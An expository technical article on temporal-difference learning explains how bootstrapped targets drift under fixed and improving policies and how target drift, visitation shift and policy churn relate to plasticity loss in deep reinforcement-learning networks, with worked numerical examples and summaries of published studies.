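# Non-Stationary Targets in Temporal-Difference Learning and the Loss of Plasticity

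## Value functions and learning from one's own predictions

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods for predicting long-run outcomes, and it is the usual way to train the part of a reinforcement-learning system that estimates future reward. The learner corrects each prediction towards a later prediction of its own, without waiting for the final outcome. When the learner is a neural network, its own output therefore supplies part of the training target, and the target changes as the network does. Researchers have linked such changing targets to plasticity loss, a decline in how well a network can fit new targets compared with a freshly initialised one. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes changing targets as fairly rare in supervised learning but built into the way deep reinforcement-learning agents train. Judging whether changing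 targets cause the decline requires some standard concepts.

### States, actions and the Q-function

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes decisions) interacts with an environment (everything the agent acts on). At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a next state s′. A policy π gives the probability of picking each action in each state. The usual assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities that do not change over time.

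The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after fifteen steps and 0.84 if it arrives after seventeen, so reaching it sooner is slightly better. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

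Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a world small enough to solve by hand. Three positions (top, middle, bottom) lie in a vertical line, with an exit beyond each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, leaving by the upper exit gives 0, and either one ends the episode. The Q-values depend on the policy, as the table shows for γ = 0.9. The always-down column matches Murphy's solution, and the coin-flip column applies the same arithmetic to an agent that moves at random.

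| State and action | Coin-flip policy | Always-down policy |
|---|---|---|
| Top, up | 0 | 0 |
| Top, down | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Middle, up | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Middle, down | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Bottom, up | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Bottom, down | 1 | 1 |

The value of an action depends on what the agent does next. Moving down from the middle has a value of 0.60 if the agent then chooses each move by flipping a coin, and 0.90 if it keeps moving down.

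### Evaluating a policy and improving it

The return from now equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking the average of both sides gives the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E( r + γ Q(s′, a′) )

Here E is the average over the next states s′ the environment may produce and the next actions a′ the policy may pick. The values in the table satisfy this equation. For example, under the coin-flip policy, moving down from the middle gives no immediate reward and leads to the bottom position, where the two actions have values of 0.34 and 1. Their average is 0.67, and 0.9 times that is 0.60.

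Policy evaluation means finding the Q-function of a fixed policy. If the environment's probabilities are known, the Bellman equation gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly. The computer can also start from any guess and repeatedly replace each Q(s, a) with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values.

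Policy improvement uses those values to build a new policy, called the greedy policy, that picks the highest-valued action in every state. Its value is at least as high as the old policy's in every state, because acting greedily for one step and then returning to the old policy cannot lower the expected return, and the same argument applies at each later step. In the coin-flip column, "down" has the higher value in all three positions, so a single improvement step produces the always-down policy. Acting greedily on the always-down column leaves the policy unchanged, so that policy is optimal.

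Alternating evaluation and improvement in this way is policy iteration. With finitely many states and actions there are only finitely many deterministic policies (eight in the example), and each round yields a strictly better one until none is left, so the process has to stop. Nothing requires a complete evaluation before each improvement, though, and practical algorithms mix partial steps of both. Q-learning goes furthest and folds the improvement into the equation itself, by replacing the policy's next action with the best one:

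Q(s, a) = E( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The solution is the Q-function of the optimal policy.

### Two ways to build a target

An agent usually does not know the environment's probabilities. It has only experience, in the form of transitions (s, a, r, s′), and must use these to construct a target, which is a number towards which it moves its current estimate of Q(s, a).

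A Monte Carlo target is the full observed return. The agent plays on to the end of the episode, adds up the discounted rewards and uses the total. This target is noisy, because it includes every accident that happened along the way, but it contains no estimates. A bootstrap target uses a single step of experience and fills in the rest with a prediction:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

If s′ ends the episode, the target is r. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the estimate, δ = y − Q(s, a). When the estimates are stored in a table, each update adds a fraction η of this error to the entry for (s, a): Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ.

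The modern theory of temporal-difference learning starts with Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method immediately raises the estimate for days like Monday, whereas the conventional method makes no change until Saturday. Sutton uses a board game to show how a later prediction can be a better training target than the actual outcome. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there to one that long experience shows is lost nine times in ten, and then wins anyway. A learner trained on outcomes would rate the new position as winning, while one trained on the next prediction would rate it as bad, which is very probably correct.

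Sutton also ran the comparison on a random walk that starts in the middle of five states and steps left or right with equal chance until it falls off one end. The task is to predict from each state the chance of ending on the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled. One-step bootstrapping gave the lowest error, and training on final outcomes gave the highest. The outcome-trained learner fit the ten walks it had seen as closely as possible, but a close fit to past walks does not guarantee accurate predictions of future ones. Bootstrapping converges to the predictions of the most likely model of the process, given the data.

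The advantage depends on the quality of the prediction inside the bootstrap target, and early in training that prediction is mostly wrong. Bootstrapping also spreads information about rewards slowly. Murphy traces Q-learning through the three-position world with every entry starting at 0 and η = 1. The first episode to reach the lower exit sets the value of "bottom, down" to 1 and leaves everything else at 0. The next episode raises "middle, down" to 0.90, and only the one after that raises "top, down" to 0.81. The target for "top, down" was 0 until then, so it changed even though the world did not. This slowness mattered when Sutton showed each training set only once, and the best method there blended short and long looks ahead. Many later algorithms compromise in this way by using the n-step return, which adds up n observed rewards before relying on a prediction.

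### From a table to a network

A table needs an entry for every state and action, which is impractical when the state is a screen image. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network whose adjustable numbers, the weights θ, determine its output Q(s, a; θ). The network passes its input through layers of simple units. The most common kind, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a unit outputs zero for some input, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's prediction, so training on that input doesn't change those weights. The outputs of the last hidden layer are called features. The final layer only takes a weighted sum of them, so they are the network's description of a state and action.

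Training minimises the squared temporal-difference error:

L(θ) = ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )², with y treated as a constant

Suppose the prediction is 0.2 and the target is 0.9. Raising the prediction would close the gap, but so would lowering the network's estimate for the next state, because the target contains that estimate. The stop-gradient leaves the second option out of the calculation by treating the target as a constant, so learning pulls the earlier prediction towards the later one and not the reverse. As Murphy points out, this means the procedure no longer minimizes any single fixed loss function, even though each update looks as if it did.

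A gradient step is one such update. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise, and the step moves all the weights a little the opposite way. For the loss above this comes to

θ ← θ + η δ ∇Q(s, a; θ)

where ∇Q is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step (it absorbs a factor of 2). In practice the network averages the gradient over a batch of transitions, and an optimiser decides what to do with the result. The most widely used optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and moves the weight by roughly

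η m / (√v + ε)

with ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight's step therefore depends on how large its gradient is compared with that weight's own recent history, and much less on the raw size.

### Target networks, replay buffers and three algorithms

Because weights are shared across all inputs, a step that raises one prediction usually shifts others, including the one inside the target. Murphy likens this to a network chasing its own tail. A target network is the standard remedy. It is a delayed copy of the value network, with weights θ⁻, that computes the bootstrap targets:

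y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Some algorithms keep the copy fixed for many updates and then replace it with the current weights. Others update it continuously as a moving average, for instance by combining 99.9% of the old copy with 0.1% of the current weights at each update. Either way, the target stays fixed, or nearly so, for long enough that the main network can make progress towards it.

Consecutive transitions look much alike, so a network that trained on them in order would see long runs of nearly identical data. A replay buffer breaks up these runs by storing past transitions, from which training draws random batches. It also lets the network use each transition many times. The amount of reuse depends on the replay ratio, which is the number of gradient updates per environment step. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal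 and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual ratio for Atari games as 0.25, or one update every four steps.

Stored transitions come from older versions of the policy, so a replay buffer suits only off-policy methods, meaning those that can learn about one policy from data that another policy gathered. On-policy methods need data from the current policy, or something very close to it. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes DQN and SAC as off-policy and PPO as on-policy, and most of the experiments on plasticity in reinforcement learning use one of these three:

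- DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015 with results on Atari games, trains a Q-network from screen images using a replay buffer and a target network, and plays the highest-valued action apart from occasional random moves.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a Q-network, the critic, on bootstrap targets from a replay buffer, alongside a policy network, the actor, which learns to favour actions with high Q-values while keeping some randomness in its choices.
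- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly from a fresh batch of its own play, limits how far any one batch can move it, and uses a value network to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected.

### Supervised training as the point of comparison

In ordinary supervised learning, the set of input–label pairs is fixed before training starts. An image classifier might train on a million photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. A photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" throughout training and appears in batches equally often from start to finish. The loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, is therefore a fixed function of the weights, and every gradient step is meant to reduce that same function.

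A temporal-difference update uses nearly the same arithmetic as a regression update, so the two are easy to confuse. Kumar and colleagues analyse deep Q-learning through a simplified scheme, fitted Q-iteration, that shows how they differ. The algorithm uses the current network to compute a target for every transition in a batch, freezes those targets, and takes some number of gradient steps to fit them. Up to that point, it is solving an ordinary regression problem with inputs and labels. It then discards the labels, computes new ones with the network it has just trained, and starts the next regression from that network's weights.

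## Bootstrapping moves the targets even under a fixed policy

Fitted Q-iteration computes new labels after every regression, even if the agent never changes its behaviour. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count bootstrapping as a source of non-stationarity separate from policy change, because the learned values follow a "gradually evolving target sequence even under a fixed policy". In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore study this non-stationarity separately from the agent's exploration. If the policy and the data are both fixed, the correct values and the frequency of each state in training stay constant, so any movement in the targets comes from the learner's own predictions.

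### A reward that travels backwards

An agent always visits four states, A, B, C and D, in that order. Leaving D gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, no other step gives a reward, and γ = 0.9. Under a fixed policy one value per state is enough, so the bootstrap target for a state is the reward plus 0.9 times the prediction for the next state. All predictions start at 0. In each sweep the learner computes targets for all four states from its current predictions, then sets each prediction to its target.

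| Sweep | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C | Target for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

As in Murphy's three-position world, the value of the reward moves back one state at a time. A's target is wrong for the first three sweeps, and the learner fits it perfectly each time. The target becomes correct on the fourth sweep. After that, every prediction equals its target, so neither changes.

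Monte Carlo targets for the same chain would be 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from the first sweep onwards. Both methods reach the same values from the same data, but the bootstrapping learner first has to fit three other sets of targets, or 99 in a chain of 100 states.

### A level that climbs

In the second case the task never ends and every step gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. Starting from a prediction of 0, the first target is 1 and the next is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The target after k rounds is

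1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.99ᵏ) / (1 − 0.99)

The target is about 9.6 after 10 rounds and 63 after 100. Its limit is 100, and it comes within 1 of that after 459 rounds.

The targets drift differently in the two cases. In the chain, they stay between 0 and 1 while their pattern across states changes. With a constant reward, every state has the same target, which rises a hundredfold (whether large targets are harmful in themselves is a separate question).

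### Why the drift dies out

Write T for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which turns a set of predictions into a set of targets. Apply it to any two sets of predictions, Q₁ and Q₂. The rewards cancel, which leaves

TQ₁(s, a) − TQ₂(s, a) = γ E( Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₂(s′, a′) )

An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the largest difference between the two sets of targets is at most γ times the largest difference between the two sets of predictions. An operation that shrinks all distances by such a factor is a contraction. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) recall in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* that, by the Banach fixed-point theorem, applying a contraction repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from any starting point.

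With exact fitting, the predictions after each round are the targets of that round, so Qₖ₊₁ = TQₖ. Taking the predictions from two consecutive rounds as Q₁ and Q₂ gives

max |Qₖ₊₁ − Qₖ| ≤ γ max |Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁|

So the largest change in each round is at most the discount factor γ times the largest change in the round before. In the chain, the successive changes are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and then 0 because there are no more states. With the constant reward, the change after k rounds is 0.99ᵏ, which halves about every 69 rounds. Summing the changes shows that no prediction can move further in total than the largest first change divided by 1 − γ. For the constant reward that limit is 100, which is exactly how far the predictions move.

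Some parts of the error fade much faster than others. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) analyses a table of values that moves continuously towards its bootstrap targets. It splits the error into patterns across states. Averaging over next states multiplies each pattern by a number λ without changing its shape, and the pattern decays as exp(−t(1 − γλ)). With γ = 0.99, an error that is equal in all states (λ = 1) decays at a rate of 0.01, while one that flips its sign at every step (λ = −1) decays at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Under a fixed policy, the longest-lasting drift is therefore in the overall level of the predictions, as in the constant-reward case. Under Monte Carlo updates, every pattern decays at the same rate.

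### Incomplete fitting and approximation error

A deep network rarely fits its targets exactly before they change. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) places exact fitting at one end of a range and the original temporal-difference algorithm, which takes a single gradient step before the targets change, at the other. DQN lies in between.

Moving only part of the way to the targets in each round makes the drift last for more rounds. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows that moving a fraction α of the way raises the contraction factor from γ to 1 − α + αγ. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.999, so the change between rounds takes about 690 rounds to halve instead of 69.

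*A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) gives a more general condition for convergence. Suppose that one training step on frozen targets shrinks the distance between any two sets of weights to at most a fraction q of what it was, and that shifting the target's weights by one unit shifts the result of the step by at most L. The rounds then converge if L is smaller than 1 − q, however many steps each round contains. In the constant-reward case, where there is only one number to learn, a step of size α gives q = 1 − α and L = αγ, so the condition holds for every γ below 1. With random sampling, the weights instead settle into a region around the fixed point, and the targets keep fluctuating slightly however long training lasts. For neural networks the condition is an assumption, which the paper does not claim holds in general.

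Values still travel backwards when each network only partly fits its targets. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with H stages, using a separate two-layer network for each stage and a new target copy after every gradient step. Actions are random throughout training, so the data distribution stays fixed. The network for stage h receives its first informative target at update H − h + 1, the same order as in the four-state chain. An imperfect prediction at a later stage is already a useful target for the stage before it, and it keeps improving while the earlier network learns from it. An earlier stage's target therefore keeps moving with each correction to later stages, rather than jumping once as in the table above. The proof covers a constructed family of tasks, and the separate networks rule out generalisation between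 stages.

Approximation error is different because more training steps cannot remove it. If a network cannot represent its targets, training can at best find the closest fit in average squared error, whereas the contraction argument concerns the largest error. Fu and colleagues explain that computing the targets and then fitting the network to them may therefore not be a contraction under any measure of distance. The network also has to represent every intermediate set of targets, not only the final values. In the four-state chain, it has to fit an abrupt jump from 0 to 1 before the gentle slope from 0.729 to 1.

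Fu and colleagues tested the effect of moving targets in eight small environments where they could compute targets for all states and actions without sampling error. Small networks often ended well short of the best solution they could represent, and larger networks did better. Only 0.9% of runs diverged. When they also tried slowing the targets, the fastest-moving targets still gave the fastest convergence and the best final performance in most cases. Only the two smallest networks did slightly better with slower targets. This is decent evidence that target drift alone does not make learning unstable. It doesn't show whether drift reduces plasticity, because the experiment measured returns and not how well the trained networks could fit something new.

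### Updates that move their own target

Achiam and colleagues work out, to first order, how strongly an update at one input affects another through the shared weights: a gradient step on (s, a) with temporal-difference error δ changes the prediction at another pair (s̄, ā) by about

η δ k(s̄, ā; s, a), where k(s̄, ā; s, a) = ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

These dot products are the entries of the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) uses the same formula for what it calls churn, the change that a batch update causes in the network's output for inputs outside the batch.

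The input that matters most here is the next state, because its prediction is part of the target. Consecutive screens of a video game look nearly identical, so k between them is often large and positive. Writing k(s, s) for the effect of the update on its own prediction and k(s′, s) for its effect on the next one, the gap between target and prediction closes by only

η δ ( k(s, s) − γ k(s′, s) )

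Suppose an update raises the prediction at state s by 0.10 and the prediction at the next state s′ by 0.08. With γ = 0.99, the target for s rises by 0.079, so the gap between prediction and target shrinks by only 0.021. The gap widens if γ k(s′, s) is larger than k(s, s), because the update then raises the target more than the prediction. A target network postpones the rise in the target until the weights are next copied.

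Asadi and colleagues analyze a classic example in which this happens. There are two states, and a single weight θ gives a prediction of θ for the first and 2θ for the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is θ = 0. The first state always leads to the second, so the first state's target is 2γθ. If the learner trains only on the first state, each exact fit multiplies θ by 2γ. With γ = 0.9, a starting value of 1 becomes 1.8, then 3.24, then 5.83. The drift grows even though the policy is fixed, there is no noise and each fit is exact. The contraction argument doesn't apply because it requires the learner to fit the targets of all states, and here the second state's prediction changes only as a side effect of fitting the first.

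Training on the second state pulls θ back towards 0, so the outcome depends on how often each state appears in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) states more generally that the side effects are not a concern when the agent updates the values it bootstraps from as often as it uses them. Predictions that are linear in the weights are guaranteed to converge if states appear in the data as often as the policy visits them in the long run.

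No comparable guarantee covers ordinary deep Q-learning. Achiam and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for convergence with a fixed kernel, but call it extremely restrictive. With γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other state–action pairs on a pair's prediction must stay below about 0.5% of that pair's influence on itself, with every pair weighted by its frequency in the data. Networks that generalise at all will usually violate this condition, yet most of them train without diverging, so it is little help in predicting when divergence will actually occur.

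Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a version of the feedback specific to rewarded transitions. When a reward raises Q(s, a), generalisation also raises Q(s′, a), the value of the same action in the next state. The maximum in the Q-learning target then tends to select that action, which raises the target again. In the idealised case where a single transition is replayed repeatedly, the estimate stops rising at r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, even if the agent can collect the reward only once. Chen and colleagues found that in the Atari game Alien, the stored action was unusually often also the highest-valued action in the next state. This fits their account but doesn't establish it, since the same move is often the right one for several consecutive frames.

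### How bootstrapping changes generalisation

The kernel changes as a network trains, which changes the strength of the feedback. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that bootstrapping tends to produce networks in which an update at one state has little useful effect on its neighbours. They recorded a well-trained agent playing three Atari games and trained new networks on the recordings. Some networks learned from fixed targets, which were the observed returns, the trained agent's Q-values, or bootstrap targets computed with the trained agent's network. Others computed bootstrap targets from their own predictions in the usual way. The researchers then measured how much an update on one transition changed the temporal-difference loss at transitions up to 30 steps earlier or later.

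With fixed targets, an update also reduced the loss nearby, especially within ten steps. With self-generated targets, the benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance, and for two of the optimisers it was slightly negative. The bootstrap formula doesn't explain the difference, because the fixed targets computed from the trained agent's network use the same formula, and networks that learned from them behaved like the others with fixed targets. Self-generated targets also move, and they are wrong early in training. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

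Bengio and colleagues suspect that inconsistent errors are part of the mechanism. Suppose there are no rewards, γ = 1, and the predictions along a trajectory are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each prediction is 1 below its target, so an update that raises one prediction and also raises the others moves them all in the right direction. If the predictions are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that shifts all the predictions the same way helps half the states and hurts the other half. In DQN agents trained on MsPacman, networks with stronger coupling between states also tended to have errors whose signs varied more between neighbours (a correlation of 0.71), and networks with high levels of both scored much worse. In a separate test on the recorded MsPacman games, reducing bootstrapping by blending in longer observed returns made the gradients at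 neighbouring states more similar.

The 2022 study by Lyle and colleagues supports the main finding with a different measure. They took one optimisation step on each of many transitions, recorded how each step changed the value of every state, and computed the approximate rank of the resulting matrix. A lookup table has full rank, because each update affects a single entry, while a network that moves all its predictions together has rank one. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank for DQN agents rose well above its initial level, so the networks had become more like tables. Without rewards it stayed low, even though those agents also trained on bootstrap targets. This suggests that bootstrapping makes a network more like a table only when the targets vary sharply from state to state, which they do early in training if rewards are frequent. Unlike the results from recorded games, these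 Atari results do not isolate target drift, because the agents chose their own actions.

If both studies are right, the feedback between neighbouring states should weaken as training proceeds, bringing the network closer to the lookup table for which the contraction argument holds. But a correction at one state would then no longer carry over to similar ones, and values would again have to propagate backwards one step at a time. This loss of generalisation is different from a loss of plasticity, because a lookup table can fit new targets indefinitely even though it does not generalise at all.

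## A better policy changes both the values and the states visited

With the policy and the data fixed, target drift usually fades as the predictions approach that policy's values. But an agent that is learning to act keeps changing its policy, and each improvement changes the solution of the Bellman equation, so the predictions have new values to approach. Improvement also changes which states the agent visits. Igl and colleagues point out that a random policy early in training reaches only states close to the starting state, and that the agent reaches more distant ones as it improves.

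### A two-state example

Every episode begins in a start state with two actions. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Going right gives no reward and leads to a second state, where action a ends the episode with a reward of 0.2 and action b ends it with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent uses Q-learning and chooses at random 10% of the time, so in each state it takes its preferred action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05.

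Suppose the agent has tried a but never b, and its estimate for b is still 0. The highest estimate in the second state is then 0.2, so the target for going right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and going left looks better at 0.5. Every prediction for an action the agent has tried matches its target, so the drift has stopped. This can last a long time, because the agent reaches the second state in only 5% of episodes and tries b in 5% of those, or once in 400 episodes on average.

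Once the agent has learned that b gives a reward of 1, the target for going right rises to 0.9. The greedy choice at the start switches to right when the estimated value of going right passes 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes six updates, or about 120 episodes, because the agent still goes right only once in 20 episodes. The table shows the values of the greedy policy, without the random moves.

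| | Prefers a, goes left | Prefers b, still goes left | Prefers b, goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going right | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Episodes that reach the second state | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Episodes in which the agent tries b | 0.25% | 4.75% | 90.25% |

The value of going right rises fivefold, which is target drift, and the second state becomes 19 times as common in the data, which is visitation shift. These changes happen at different times. When the agent learns to prefer b, the value of going right rises, but visits to the second state stay at 5%. Those visits increase only when the agent switches from left to right, and that switch doesn't change any of the four Q-values. If other states came before the start state, the increase in the start state's value from 0.5 to 0.9 would also spread back through them, one state at a time.

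The solution to Q-learning, the optimal Q-function, stays the same throughout training. A learner that updated every state and action in every round would approach it steadily. In practice, an agent updates only the actions it has tried, so its targets can settle at the wrong values and start moving again when it tries a new action that turns out to be better.

### The value-improvement path

Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, describe the agent's task as a sequence of prediction problems, one for each policy it passes through. A value-improvement path is a sequence of value functions Q₀, Q₁, …, Q\* that ends at the optimal one and satisfies

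Qᵢ₊₁(s, a) ≥ Qᵢ(s, a) for every state s and action a

Policy iteration produces such a path because each greedy policy is at least as good as the last in every state. In the two-state example, starting from the policy that prefers left and a, the path has only two distinct members. They differ in the value of going right, which is 0.18 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

For any two value functions on a value-improvement path, one is at least as high as the other for every state and action, which isn't true of value functions in general. In Murphy's three-position world, for example, one policy moves down from the bottom position and up from the other two. Its value for "middle, down" is 0.90, above the coin-flip policy's 0.60, but its value for "middle, up" is 0, below the coin-flip policy's 0.15. No value-improvement path can therefore contain both policies' value functions.

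Because of this ordering, once the agent has reached a value function, its network will not later have to represent any function that is lower anywhere. Dabney and colleagues note that, for a fixed discount factor, the length of policy iteration's path grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, even though the number of better policies can grow exponentially.

Deep reinforcement learning follows such a path only roughly. Approximation errors can make a new policy worse than the old one, which breaks the ordering. Algorithms that improve the policy before they have finished evaluating it pass through intermediate functions that may not be the value function of any policy.

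### Features fitted to one value function may not fit the next

A Q-network with at least as many features as actions can fit a policy's values perfectly with features that encode only those values. If the current policy gives two states the same value for every action, these features could be identical in both states, and then no final-layer weights can give the states different values. If a better policy gives the two states values of 0.2 and 0.9, the features have to change. Dabney and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the current value function in the role of the finite training set.

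They also prove a bound for a fixed set of features, extending an earlier result by Munos. Suppose a weighted sum of the features can approximate every value function on the path that approximate policy iteration actually follows, with an error of at most ε. In the long run, the gap between the optimal values and those of the agent's policies is then at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²

The error here is a root-mean-square error over states and actions, weighted by how the current, next and optimal policies move through the environment. A small error on the training data is therefore not enough to satisfy the assumption. The bound is also loose. It equals 180ε for γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values with γ = 0.99 can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. It supports the idea that features should suit the whole path, but it can't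 be used to predict how well a particular agent will do.

To test the idea, Dabney and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each and saved the network every 2 million frames. The baseline was Double DQN, which reduces DQN's overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. Four other agents added auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions the network makes from the same features. Two predicted values related to past policies or past value estimates, and the other two used randomly generated reward functions.

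The researchers then froze the features from each saved network, fitted new final-layer weights to the Q-values of networks saved up to 15 snapshots (30 million frames) earlier or later, and measured the error on held-out data. Agents whose features fitted later value functions better also tended to score better, and the two agents that predicted past values did best. According to the abstract, adding the value-improvement path as an auxiliary task roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores.

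The correlation between error on future value functions and future score varied between agents. It was −0.995 for the agent that predicted the values of past policies, −0.52 for Double DQN, and +0.37 for one of the random-reward agents, though this last figure was not statistically significant. Dabney and colleagues acknowledge that a good representation could produce both a low error and a high score, so the correlations don't show that low error causes high scores.

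The test also combines both kinds of change, because the states for each fit came from running the later or earlier policy. A poor fit could mean that the values had changed, that the states were unfamiliar, or both. Because the features were frozen, the test measures how well the old features suit a new value function. It does not measure how easily further training could change those features, which is the question relevant to plasticity.

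### How fast the visited states change

A small change in policy can cause a large change in the states visited, because its effects add up over an episode. For example, an agent that deviates with a probability of 1% at each step has a 63% chance of deviating at least once in 100 steps. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) uses a standard result that limits the effect. If the agent's action probabilities change by at most δ(1 − γ) in every state, the distribution of visited states and actions changes by at most δ (both measured as the share of probability that moves, with later visits discounted). With γ = 0.99, changing 0.1% of the choices in every state can shift up to 10% of the visits, and changing 1% could in principle shift all of them.

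Improving a policy safely requires accurate values in the states that the next policy will visit, but the training data come from policies the agent has already used. Sandhu and Parr call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The classic solution is to change the policy very little at a time. With γ = 0.99, the theoretical guarantee of improvement requires a change of less than a quarter of a percent in every state. PPO also limits its changes, but they are typically at least 20 times too large for the guarantee to apply.

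In Sandhu and Parr's experiment in Four Rooms, a small grid world, PPO changed its policy while its value estimates were still poor, and its performance collapsed around iteration 80. The value network had overestimated rarely visited regions, which led to bad decisions there. Later policies avoided those regions, so the agent never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. In their alternative method, the value network keeps learning the values of one fixed policy while a second, changing policy gathers the data. The agent adopts the second policy only when the value estimates have settled, or after a maximum number of rounds.

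On 16 Atari games, a version that changed the evaluated policy only every ninth round made changes about six times as large as PPO's. Its median score was 104% of PPO's and its geometric mean was 133%. An agent can therefore learn well with large policy improvements if the value estimates have time to adjust. But the data-gathering policy still changed in small steps, slightly smaller than PPO's on average, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could learn well when its data changes suddenly.

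A replay buffer slows visitation shift by mixing the data of many past policies. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, write this as a running average. If the buffer keeps everything, then after episode k + 1 its distribution of states and actions is

μₖ₊₁ = (k / (k + 1)) μₖ + (1 / (k + 1)) dₖ₊₁

where μₖ is the distribution after k episodes and dₖ₊₁ comes from the newest episode alone. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has stored 1,000 episodes when its greedy choice flips from left to right. On average, 50 of them include the second state. After 100 more episodes that share has risen from 5% to only about 13%, and it takes 1,000 more to reach 50%. An on-policy method such as PPO, which trains on fresh data, would go from 5% to 95% between one batch and the next.

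Real buffers have a limited size and discard the oldest data. The Double DQN agent in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) stores a million transitions, about 2% of the experience in a run of 200 million frames. It makes one update for every four transitions, so new data take 250,000 updates to completely replace the old.

The buffer does not reduce target drift, because it stores rewards and next states but not targets, which the agent recomputes each time it draws a transition. An old transition in which the agent went right has a target of 0.18 before the agent learns about b and 0.9 afterwards, once the target network has caught up. The averaging also keeps newly reached states rare in the training data just when the agent most needs accurate values for them. Wu and colleagues link this to plasticity loss through the shrinking gradient from new data.

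### Policy churn

Policies in deep reinforcement learning change much more than they need to in order to improve. Schaul and colleagues compared networks before and after a single gradient update and measured the share of replay buffer states in which the greedy action changed. Across 15 Atari games, the share was about 9% for Double DQN. For R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network and 192 parallel actors, it was about 6%. They call this policy churn. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

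Double DQN makes about ten million updates in a full run, so at this rate the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Exact value iteration on small problems changes it about once in total. Churn also continues when there is nothing left to improve. In Pong, where the trained agent's play was arguably optimal, each update changed about 5% of greedy actions.

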